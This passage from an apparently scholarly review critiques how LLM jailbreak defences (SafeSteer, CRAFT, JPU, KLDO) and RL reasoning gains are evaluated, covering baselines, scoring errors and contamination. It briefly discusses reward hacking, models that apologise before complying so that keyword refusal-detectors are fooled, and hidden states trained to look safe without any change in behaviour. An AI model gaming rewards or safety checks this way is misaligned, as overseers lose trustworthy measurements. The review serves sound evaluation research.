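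| Model | No defence | System prompt | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2.87 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.59 | 4.46 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.26 | 2.44 | 4.06 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 3.75 | 0.69 | 3.54 |

The prompt made three of the four models safer than SafeSteer did. It may also have made the models refuse more harmless requests, which these benchmarks don't measure. Supporting the claim that SafeSteer offers the best trade-off between safety and capability therefore requires comparing it with a prompted model on both measures.

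DPO does appear in the SafeSteer study, but as a very weak baseline. It learned from an even mix of helpfulness and safety preferences, and on Llama 3 it raised the attack success rate from 3.75% to 15.76%. SafeSteer's lead over it splits as follows:

$$15.76 - 3.54 = \underbrace{(3.75 - 3.54)}_{\text{gain over no defence}} + \underbrace{(15.76 - 3.75)}_{\text{DPO below no defence}} = 0.21 + 12.01$$

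SafeSteer also trained on less data than the other methods. It used 100 harmful prompts, plus 320 instructions to find the refusal direction, while the others used 40% or all of a large safety dataset. The study shows that SafeSteer works with little data, but showing that it needs less than the other methods would require training them on the same few hundred prompts.

For CRAFT, the headline is an 89.6% improvement in the safety of final answers over the starting models. Averaged over two models and two benchmarks, the harm score fell from 0.436 to 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. The preference method IPO had already brought it down to 0.069:

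$$0.436 - 0.044 = \underbrace{(0.436 - 0.069)}_{\text{IPO}} + \underbrace{(0.069 - 0.044)}_{\text{CRAFT's lead over IPO}} = 0.367 + 0.025$$

Even this lead may partly reflect the choice of judge. CRAFT's reward for safe answers uses the StrongReject score, which is also the main test score. The rival methods weren't trained on that score. Luo and colleagues repeated one benchmark with Llama Guard as the judge, and CRAFT kept the best average on both models. This is a useful check, although Llama Guard had also helped validate the labels in CRAFT's training data.

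The best evidence that hidden states matter comes from a control in the CRAFT study that removes the stage organising the hidden states and keeps only the reward for a safe final answer. For Qwen3, the average harm score over reasoning and answers was 0.524 before training, 0.423 with this reward alone and 0.099 with the full method. But IPO, which also works on the text, reached 0.130 on the same model, so a good output-based method can come close. KTO would have been easy to add, because the training data already has safe and unsafe labels for pieces of reasoning. Without that comparison, we don't know how well training on those labels with an ordinary output loss would work.

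None of the four studies includes latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's activations during training. This omission matters most for JPU, because its gain might come from training against fresh attacks rather than from tracing connections. Wang and colleagues tested a version that retrained random connections, and it lost most of the protection. So the choice of connections matters within their method, but a different kind of adversarial training might protect a model as well without tracing connections.

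JPU was also trained on some of the harmful requests used to test it. Its training requests came from AdvB-Short, a set of 50 that is also used in the final evaluation's mixture of jailbreaks. In a cleaner test, with requests from a different collection called MaliciousInstruct, 1% of attacks succeeded against JPU on Llama 2, compared with 7% for the best rivals. On Llama 3, the figures were 4% and 6%.

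### Separation between safe and harmful prompts

The KLDO study is the only one of the four with KTO and BCO, and it connects them to representations through a theory about their losses. Haldar and colleagues show that the lowest loss a method can reach depends on how different the desirable and undesirable answers are. For KTO with equal weights, it is

$$\min L_{\text{KTO}} = 1 - D_{\text{TV}},$$

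where $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two sets of answers. This distance is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. BCO corresponds in the same way to another measure of difference, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. KLDO is a new loss built to match a third, the KL divergence:

$$L_{\text{KLDO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{desirable}}[\beta r] + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{undesirable}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big].$$

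DPO does not correspond to any known measure of how far apart two distributions are. In simulations, the quantity it does correspond to levelled off early as the distributions moved apart, so Haldar and colleagues expected DPO to separate safe and harmful prompts less well.

Haldar and colleagues' theory is about answers and their probabilities. They also prove that a classifier built from an ideally trained model's output probabilities can distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones. Neither result shows that the prompts' internal representations move apart; they tested that by experiment.

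They trained five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 628 harmful and 628 harmless prompts. Each prompt had a good and a bad answer, in what they call the compliance-refusal format. The good answer refuses a harmful prompt or helps with a harmless one, and the bad answer does the reverse. All four losses used the same learning rate, a β of 0.1 and five passes through the data.

After training, Haldar and colleagues recorded the last layer's representation of each prompt and fitted a normal distribution to the safe prompts and another to the harmful ones. The Bhattacharyya distance measures how little the two overlap:

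$$D_B = \frac{1}{8}(\mu_s - \mu_u)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_s - \mu_u) + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_s|\,|\Sigma_u|}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{\Sigma_s + \Sigma_u}{2}.$$

$\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the centres of the safe and unsafe clusters, and $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_u$ are their covariance matrices, which describe their spread. The first term grows as the centres move apart relative to the spread, and the second grows as the clusters differ more in shape or size. In one dimension with equal spreads, the distance is $2^2/8 = 0.5$ when the centres are two standard deviations apart and 2 when they are four apart.

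The paper omits the square root from this formula. Without it, two identical clusters would have a distance of $-\frac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma|$ instead of zero, and the result would depend on the scale of each model's activations. If the code has the same error, distances from different models can't be compared.

The table gives the distance, followed by the attack success rate on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests.

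| Starting model | Before training | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2.10 | 2.91; 6.2% | 3.71; 13.3% | 6.50; 4.7% | 5.75; 10.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.01 | 3.67; 21.2% | 4.06; 3.3% | 3.43; 0.0% | 4.42; 8.1% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 1.14 | 1.20; 5.0% | 1.76; 4.2% | 2.91; 1.7% | 10.13; 2.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 2.10 | 2.02; 87.7% | 5.01; 40.4% | 8.94; 3.1% | 5.98; 1.9% |
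| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.17 | 4.10; 4.6% | 4.25; 1.0% | 11.77; 0.6% | 9.19; 0.2% |

Separation appeared with every loss, and the distance grew in 19 of the 20 cases. In the other case, Mistral with DPO, it fell slightly, from 2.10 to 2.02. Before training, Mistral and Llama 3.2 have identical values on both of the paper's clustering measures, so one model's values may be a copying error.

KLDO, the new method, doesn't clearly beat the existing methods. BCO had the lowest average attack success rate, 2.0% against KLDO's 4.8%, but a judge model preferred KLDO's answers to BCO's on three of the five models.

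### How well separation tracks attack success

Haldar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.44 between distance and attack success, so distance accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The correlation depends on how it is calculated. The 20 attack success rates in their table give −0.30, or −0.54 on a logarithmic scale, which excludes the one rate of zero. Leaving out the Mistral model trained with DPO weakens the −0.30 correlation to −0.18.

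A developer who chose the loss with the largest separation for each model would have gotten the lowest attack success rate on only one of the five, about what random guessing among the four losses would achieve. That loss had the second-lowest rate on three others, so the measure has some value. On Llama 2, however, BCO had the smallest separation of the four losses and no successful attacks.

A likely reason for the weak link is that a model can recognise a harmful prompt and still answer it. The starting models already separated the two kinds of prompt. If the clusters are normal with equal spreads and the distances follow the standard formula, a distance of 2.10 puts their centres 4.1 standard deviations apart, and a dividing line halfway between them would sort 98% of the prompts correctly. Similarly, the CRAFT study found that safe and unsafe reasoning occupied clearly different regions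 in Qwen3 before any safety training, yet the model scored 0.687 for harmful reasoning on JailbreakBench.

Attacks can also change the representation. The distance describes ordinary harmful prompts, while a jailbreak may look to the model like a safe one.

Training directly on representations makes the problem worse, because it can improve the measure without improving behaviour. Luo and colleagues prove that CRAFT's reward for agreement rules out models whose hidden states look unsafe behind a safe answer. Their proof assumes that training can shift the final hidden state without changing the model's outputs. If so, training can make the hidden state look safe while the model writes exactly the same text. Separation can help explain why a defence works, but showing that it works requires attacking the model.

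### SFT on the same safety data

The KLDO study doesn't compare KTO with the simplest alternative, SFT on the good answers alone. Those answers are refusals for harmful prompts and helpful replies for harmless ones, so a model can't learn to produce them without telling the two kinds of prompt apart. SFT might therefore produce the same separation, and the experiment doesn't show that the separation requires a loss that uses undesirable answers.

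SFT might also account for much of the safety. Four of the five starting models only continued text instead of answering questions, so any training on these answers would have changed them a lot. Haldar and colleagues give this as their reason for not reporting attack success before training. But the Llama 2 model had already been through SFT, so they could have reported a starting score for it.

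Training on the undesirable answers may help or, as in Ma and colleagues' personalisation study, do harm. Comparing three runs from the same starting model would show which: SFT on the good answers, KTO on all the answers, and SFT followed by KTO.

### One pool of prompts for both families

The two families of methods need different inputs, but the same dataset can provide both. The KLDO study's data, which contains two answers to each of 1,256 prompts, could provide the inputs for all of the main competing methods.

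| Method | What it would take from the pool |
|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction, with its wording chosen on the same validation prompts as the other methods' settings |
| SFT | 1,256 good answers |
| DPO | 1,256 preference pairs |
| KTO and BCO | 2,512 answers, each labelled desirable or undesirable |
| Steering with a difference in means | Activations on 628 harmful and 628 harmless prompts |
| Circuit breakers | 628 harmful answers, with the helpful answers and refusals as benign text |

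The methods still don't learn from the same information. SFT and circuit breakers, for instance, don't use the 628 refusals of harmless prompts. KTO might also make twice as many updates as DPO in one pass over the data, as it may have in the UltraFeedback test, so researchers should report whether they matched updates or passes.

The format of the data pool can favour one family of methods. Haldar and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 on a version of the pool in which the bad answer to a harmless prompt was a weaker model's attempt to help. KTO's attack success rate was 23.3 points higher than DPO's in this format, compared with 7.1 points in the compliance-refusal format. This may be because converting the pairs into labels marked reasonable answers as undesirable. A fair test would use both formats, or the one that matches the feedback a developer has.

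Scores can replace labels if the pool has none. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where a reward function scores answers that the model writes during training. Its method, f-GRPO, treats answers with above-average rewards as desirable and the rest as undesirable. These labels are relative, so a safe answer can count as undesirable if the model's other answers to the same prompt scored higher.

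A second method, f-HAL, adds a loss on fixed preference data. Haldar and colleagues report that this reduces reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a learned reward, during safety training. They also prove that f-HAL raises the average reward if better answers never get lower rewards. Reward hacking depends on cases where that condition fails, so the proof does not apply to it, and experiments have to show whether f-HAL reduces it. The natural baselines are each of the two parts of f-HAL alone, trained with the same reward model and preference data.

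Once every method has its data, the comparison needs equal limits on side effects. Most methods have a setting that trades safety against usefulness, such as the strength of a steering vector or β in KTO. Write $R$ for the share of harmless requests a model refuses and $C$ for its score on general ability, with $R_0$ and $C_0$ for the starting model. Researchers could choose for each method the setting $s$ that solves

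$$\min_s \text{ASR}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(s) \le R_0 + 2, \quad C(s) \ge C_0 - 1,$$

with all values in percentage points. The limits of 2 and 1 are only examples, but they have to be the same for every method, and researchers should fix them before they see the results.

Limiting how many harmless requests a model may refuse can reverse a ranking. Suppose the starting model refuses 4% of harmless requests, so the limit is 6%. A steering vector at full strength lets 1% of attacks through but refuses 30% of harmless requests. At half strength, it lets 9% of attacks through and refuses 6% of harmless requests. KTO lets 5% of attacks through and refuses 5% of harmless requests. Full-strength steering ranks first if only attacks count, but KTO ranks first among the options within the limit. Like the full-strength vector in this example, the steered teacher in the SafeSteer study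 almost never complied with harmful requests but also refused harmless ones.

The harmless requests have to include some that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. CRAFT's tests of lost ability consist of mathematics and programming problems, which a model can solve perfectly while refusing such requests. The training pool needs them too, whichever method is used. The harmless prompts in the KLDO study came from a general collection of instructions, so researchers who reuse its data would have to add some that sound dangerous.

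## Reinforcement-learning gains over an under-measured starting model

The starting model needs no training or tuning to serve as a baseline, but its score can still be wrong. If the test misreads the model's answers, any training that prevents the misreading looks like progress. This problem affected several 2025 papers on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning.

In this kind of training, the reward comes from a program that compares the model's final answers with the known solution. Some papers reported the surprising result that models improved even when they were trained on a single problem, rewarded for their own confidence, or rewarded at random.

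### Seven papers and their starting scores

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting-model scores in seven popular papers of this kind with scores from the models' developers or from a standardised evaluation. In most of the papers the starting score was much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model.

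The table covers two of the seven papers. *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with several deliberately bad ones. The other paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one example, and its scores are taken from Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* The standard scores come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). All scores are percentages on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

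| What training rewarded | Start, as reported | Start, standard test | After training | Reported gain | Gain over standard start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer in the right format | 49.4 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| Random answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Wrong answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 74.0 | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Correct answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.2 | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Correct answers to one example (1.5 billion) | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

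The clearest case is the first row, where the reward depends only on whether the final answer is in the expected box. Training with this reward raises the model's score to about what the untrained model gets on the standard test. Graphcore Research made the same correction in a review, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, and concluded that it nearly eliminates several of the gains, but not all. The single example still yields a gain of about 22 points, although the standard score for that starting model is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs.

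### How an unread answer becomes a gain

The scoring program looks for the final answer in a fixed place, usually a LaTeX box. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may solve the problem and end with "so the total is 42". The program finds no box and marks the answer wrong. During training, a similar program rewards correct answers only if they are in a box, so the model soon learns to use one. Its score then rises even if it solves no more problems than before, and the researchers attribute the gain to better reasoning.

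Suppose a model solves 65 of 100 problems before training, but the program can't read 20 of those answers. It scores 45. After training it solves 68, the program misses only 2, and the score is 66:

$$66 - 45 = \underbrace{(68 - 65)}_{\text{more problems solved}} + \underbrace{(20 - 2)}_{\text{fewer answers missed}} = 3 + 18$$

The last column of the table above is also flawed, because it compares a starting score from one test with a trained score from another. In the example, this would give a gain of 66 − 65 = 1, which is too low because the program still misses two of the trained model's answers. If the two tests differ only in how well they read answers, and training leaves fewer answers unread, the true gain lies between the last column's figure and the reported gain. For random rewards, that range would be 6.5 to 21.4 points. The comparison by Chandak and colleagues therefore shows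 that the papers' evidence is too weak to support their claims, but it doesn't show that the training achieved nothing.

Li's starting scores in the study of 20 DPO variants probably had the same fault.

### Temperature, prompts and worked examples

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, also affects scores. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, several of the seven papers used a temperature of 0 or 0.1, which lowered the starting models' scores. In one case, the model's documentation warns against using 0. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied only the temperature, between 0 and 1, and saw scores change by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, changed scores by up to 8 points.

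Using the same temperature for both models doesn't guarantee a fair test. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. A high temperature may therefore lower the trained model's score less than the starting model's. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend giving each model its own best settings. Researchers should choose these on separate problems, or the model tried with more settings will be more likely to score well by luck.

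The choice of prompt template can also lower the starting model's measured score. Instruction-tuned models score lower without the markers that normally surround a user's message, whereas base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may score higher without them. A model trained with a template has adapted to it over thousands of attempts that its starting model has not had. A tight length limit also lowers scores, since an answer cut off halfway is marked wrong.

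Few-shot examples are solved problems placed before the question. They show the model the expected format without changing its weights, so they are an easy alternative to training. Chandak and colleagues concede that it isn't quite fair to compare a trained model tested without examples to a starting model tested with them, but they argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. Intuitor, one of the seven methods, rewards a model for its own certainty. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the model trained this way did not exceed its starting model's official few-shot score.

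### One question on a 30-item test

Scores vary even when the program reads every answer correctly. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points on AIME'24, a popular set of 30 competition problems, and 2.5 points on AMC'23, which has 40. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that changing only the seed moved scores by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23.

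They call these figures standard deviations in one place, which can't be right for AIME'24. If $p_i$ is the chance that a model solves problem $i$ and its attempts are independent, the standard deviation of one run is

$$\frac{1}{30}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{30} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{30}} \approx 9.1 \text{ points.}$$

The 15 points are more likely a gap between runs. The standard deviations in their main results stay within the limit, and the largest is 8.9, on AIME'24. Averaging ten runs, as they recommend, cuts this noise to about a third, but it doesn't remove the luck of which 30 problems are on the test.

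Hardware and software also affect scores. The same model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Switching the evaluation software lowered one model's score from 22.2 to 17.7 and left another's at 26.6.

Differences of this size can account for a method's entire gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested nine models that other teams had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning. The starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24. Three models from the Open-RS project, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, averaged 28.9% to 31.3%. Only DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0% on AIME'24, improved significantly across the benchmarks.

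### Testing both models the same way

A better test might raise the starting score and the trained score by the same amount, leaving the gain unchanged. Testing both models under one protocol would show whether it does. Hochlehnert and colleagues made this comparison on MATH-500 for several models trained with correct rewards, and included the instruction-tuned versions that Qwen's developers had released.

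| Starting model | Start | After reinforcement learning | Developers' instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 76.5 to 79.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 77.9 and 83.9 | 77.1 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improves scores here, by 12 to 22 points. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though, the gains are 12 to 15 points, about half of the 28.8 that *Spurious Rewards* first reported for correct rewards. All four models made from the Math versions scored below the developers' instruction-tuned model, three of them by at least 3.5 points and the fourth by 1.2.

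None of these models learned from random rewards, so the table doesn't show whether random rewards help. The models from *Spurious Rewards* are public, so the same test could be run on them. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, maintains that the results hold across several prompts. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* keeps the 21.4 points for random rewards and gives 29.1 for correct ones.

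The follow-up post also contains the strongest evidence for the critics. Replacing Qwen's default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Adding a sentence that suggested solving the problem in Python raised it by 15.0 points. Both sides accept that the model already had the ability, but they disagree about whether random-reward training deserves attention if changing the prompt raises the score almost as much.

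The team attributes the effect of random rewards to a clip in GRPO, the training algorithm, that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can then fall only to 0.72, but its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. The clip therefore blocks some decreases but no increases, so random rewards make likely behaviour more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the likely behaviour was reasoning in computer code, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted toward the option that the starting model already favoured, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not.

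A random reward is therefore a poor inert control under GRPO. It removes the information from the reward but leaves this bias in place.

### Contamination as a rival explanation

Contamination means that the model's pretraining data included test problems. Reinforcement learning might then bring out remembered answers instead of improving reasoning. Contamination and faulty scoring need separate checks, because reading answers more carefully fixes only the scoring and using new problems fixes only the contamination.

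Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the problems word for word, and Llama-3.1-8B 3.8%. With 80% of the text, even Llama completed 17.8%, so some endings are easy to guess.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used a generator that produces new arithmetic problems of any length, which no model can have seen. On these problems, accurate rewards brought steady improvement, but random and incorrect rewards did not. This fits the view that contamination produced the surprising results on MATH-500, but the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500.

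### When the surprising results hold

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) offers another explanation. It proposes that weak training signals work when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on MATH-500 and two kinds of logic task, Operation and SynLogic. Operation comes from a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge, and the contamination test found no exact matches there. SynLogic consists of generated puzzles that the model can hardly solve at first.

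| Training | MATH-500 | Operation | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 |
| One selected example | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 |
| Rewards for format only | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 |

Random rewards nearly doubled the score on Operation, so they can help without contamination. On SynLogic, correct rewards did far better than anything else, and the single example had no effect. The format-only row is a control that rules out formatting as the source of the 41-point gain on SynLogic.

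The MATH-500 column understates the starting model's score, the fault that Chandak and colleagues criticised. It gives 40.8%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.6%. Against that higher score, training with correct rewards adds 6.4 points, training on the single example leaves the score level, and training with random rewards lowers it by 7.1 points. These differences again compare scores from two separate tests, but the 30-point gain from correct rewards can't be taken at face value.

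Pass@k has a related problem, because it doesn't distinguish a capable model from one with an unreliable format. Suppose a model solves every problem but uses the right format only 27% of the time. It scores 27% on single attempts, but its pass@16 is $1 - 0.73^{16}$, or over 99%. By this measure it is good at the task, yet training on format alone would greatly raise its single-attempt score. This may have happened to some extent with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Operation, where random rewards added 8.8 points and format rewards 8.4. For Qwen, format rewards gave only 10.0 of the 26.4 points, so formatting explains less of the gain.

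### Refusals, abstentions and repeated attacks

Automatic scoring of refusals can fail in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and a program recognises refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". If 30 of the refusals are worded differently, the program counts them as successful attacks and reports a success rate of 50% instead of 20%. Safety training that only teaches the model to use the stock phrase when it refuses would then appear to lower the attack success rate by 30 percentage points. A model may also learn to apologise before giving the harmful answer, which the program would wrongly count as a refusal.

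A language model can judge refusals instead, but Tu and colleagues warn that even changing the seed or the order of options can shift its judgements by as much as the gains papers report. They recommend rewording the judge's prompt to check whether the result holds, and reporting how often different judges agree.

A scoring program can also mark "I don't know" unfairly. When Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered and a version trained by reinforcement learning left 103. On questions that the compared models had attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. A test that counts only correct answers could still show a gain, because the trained model guesses more often. A version trained by SFT left 102 unanswered, so the effect isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

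Both models also need the same number of attempts. Tu and colleagues describe papers in which the trained model gets many tries per problem and the starting model only a few. The equivalent in a safety test would be attacking the undefended model 20 times per request and the defended one once. If every attack has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one attack succeeds on 64% of requests to the undefended model and 5% of requests to the defended one, even though the two are equally safe.
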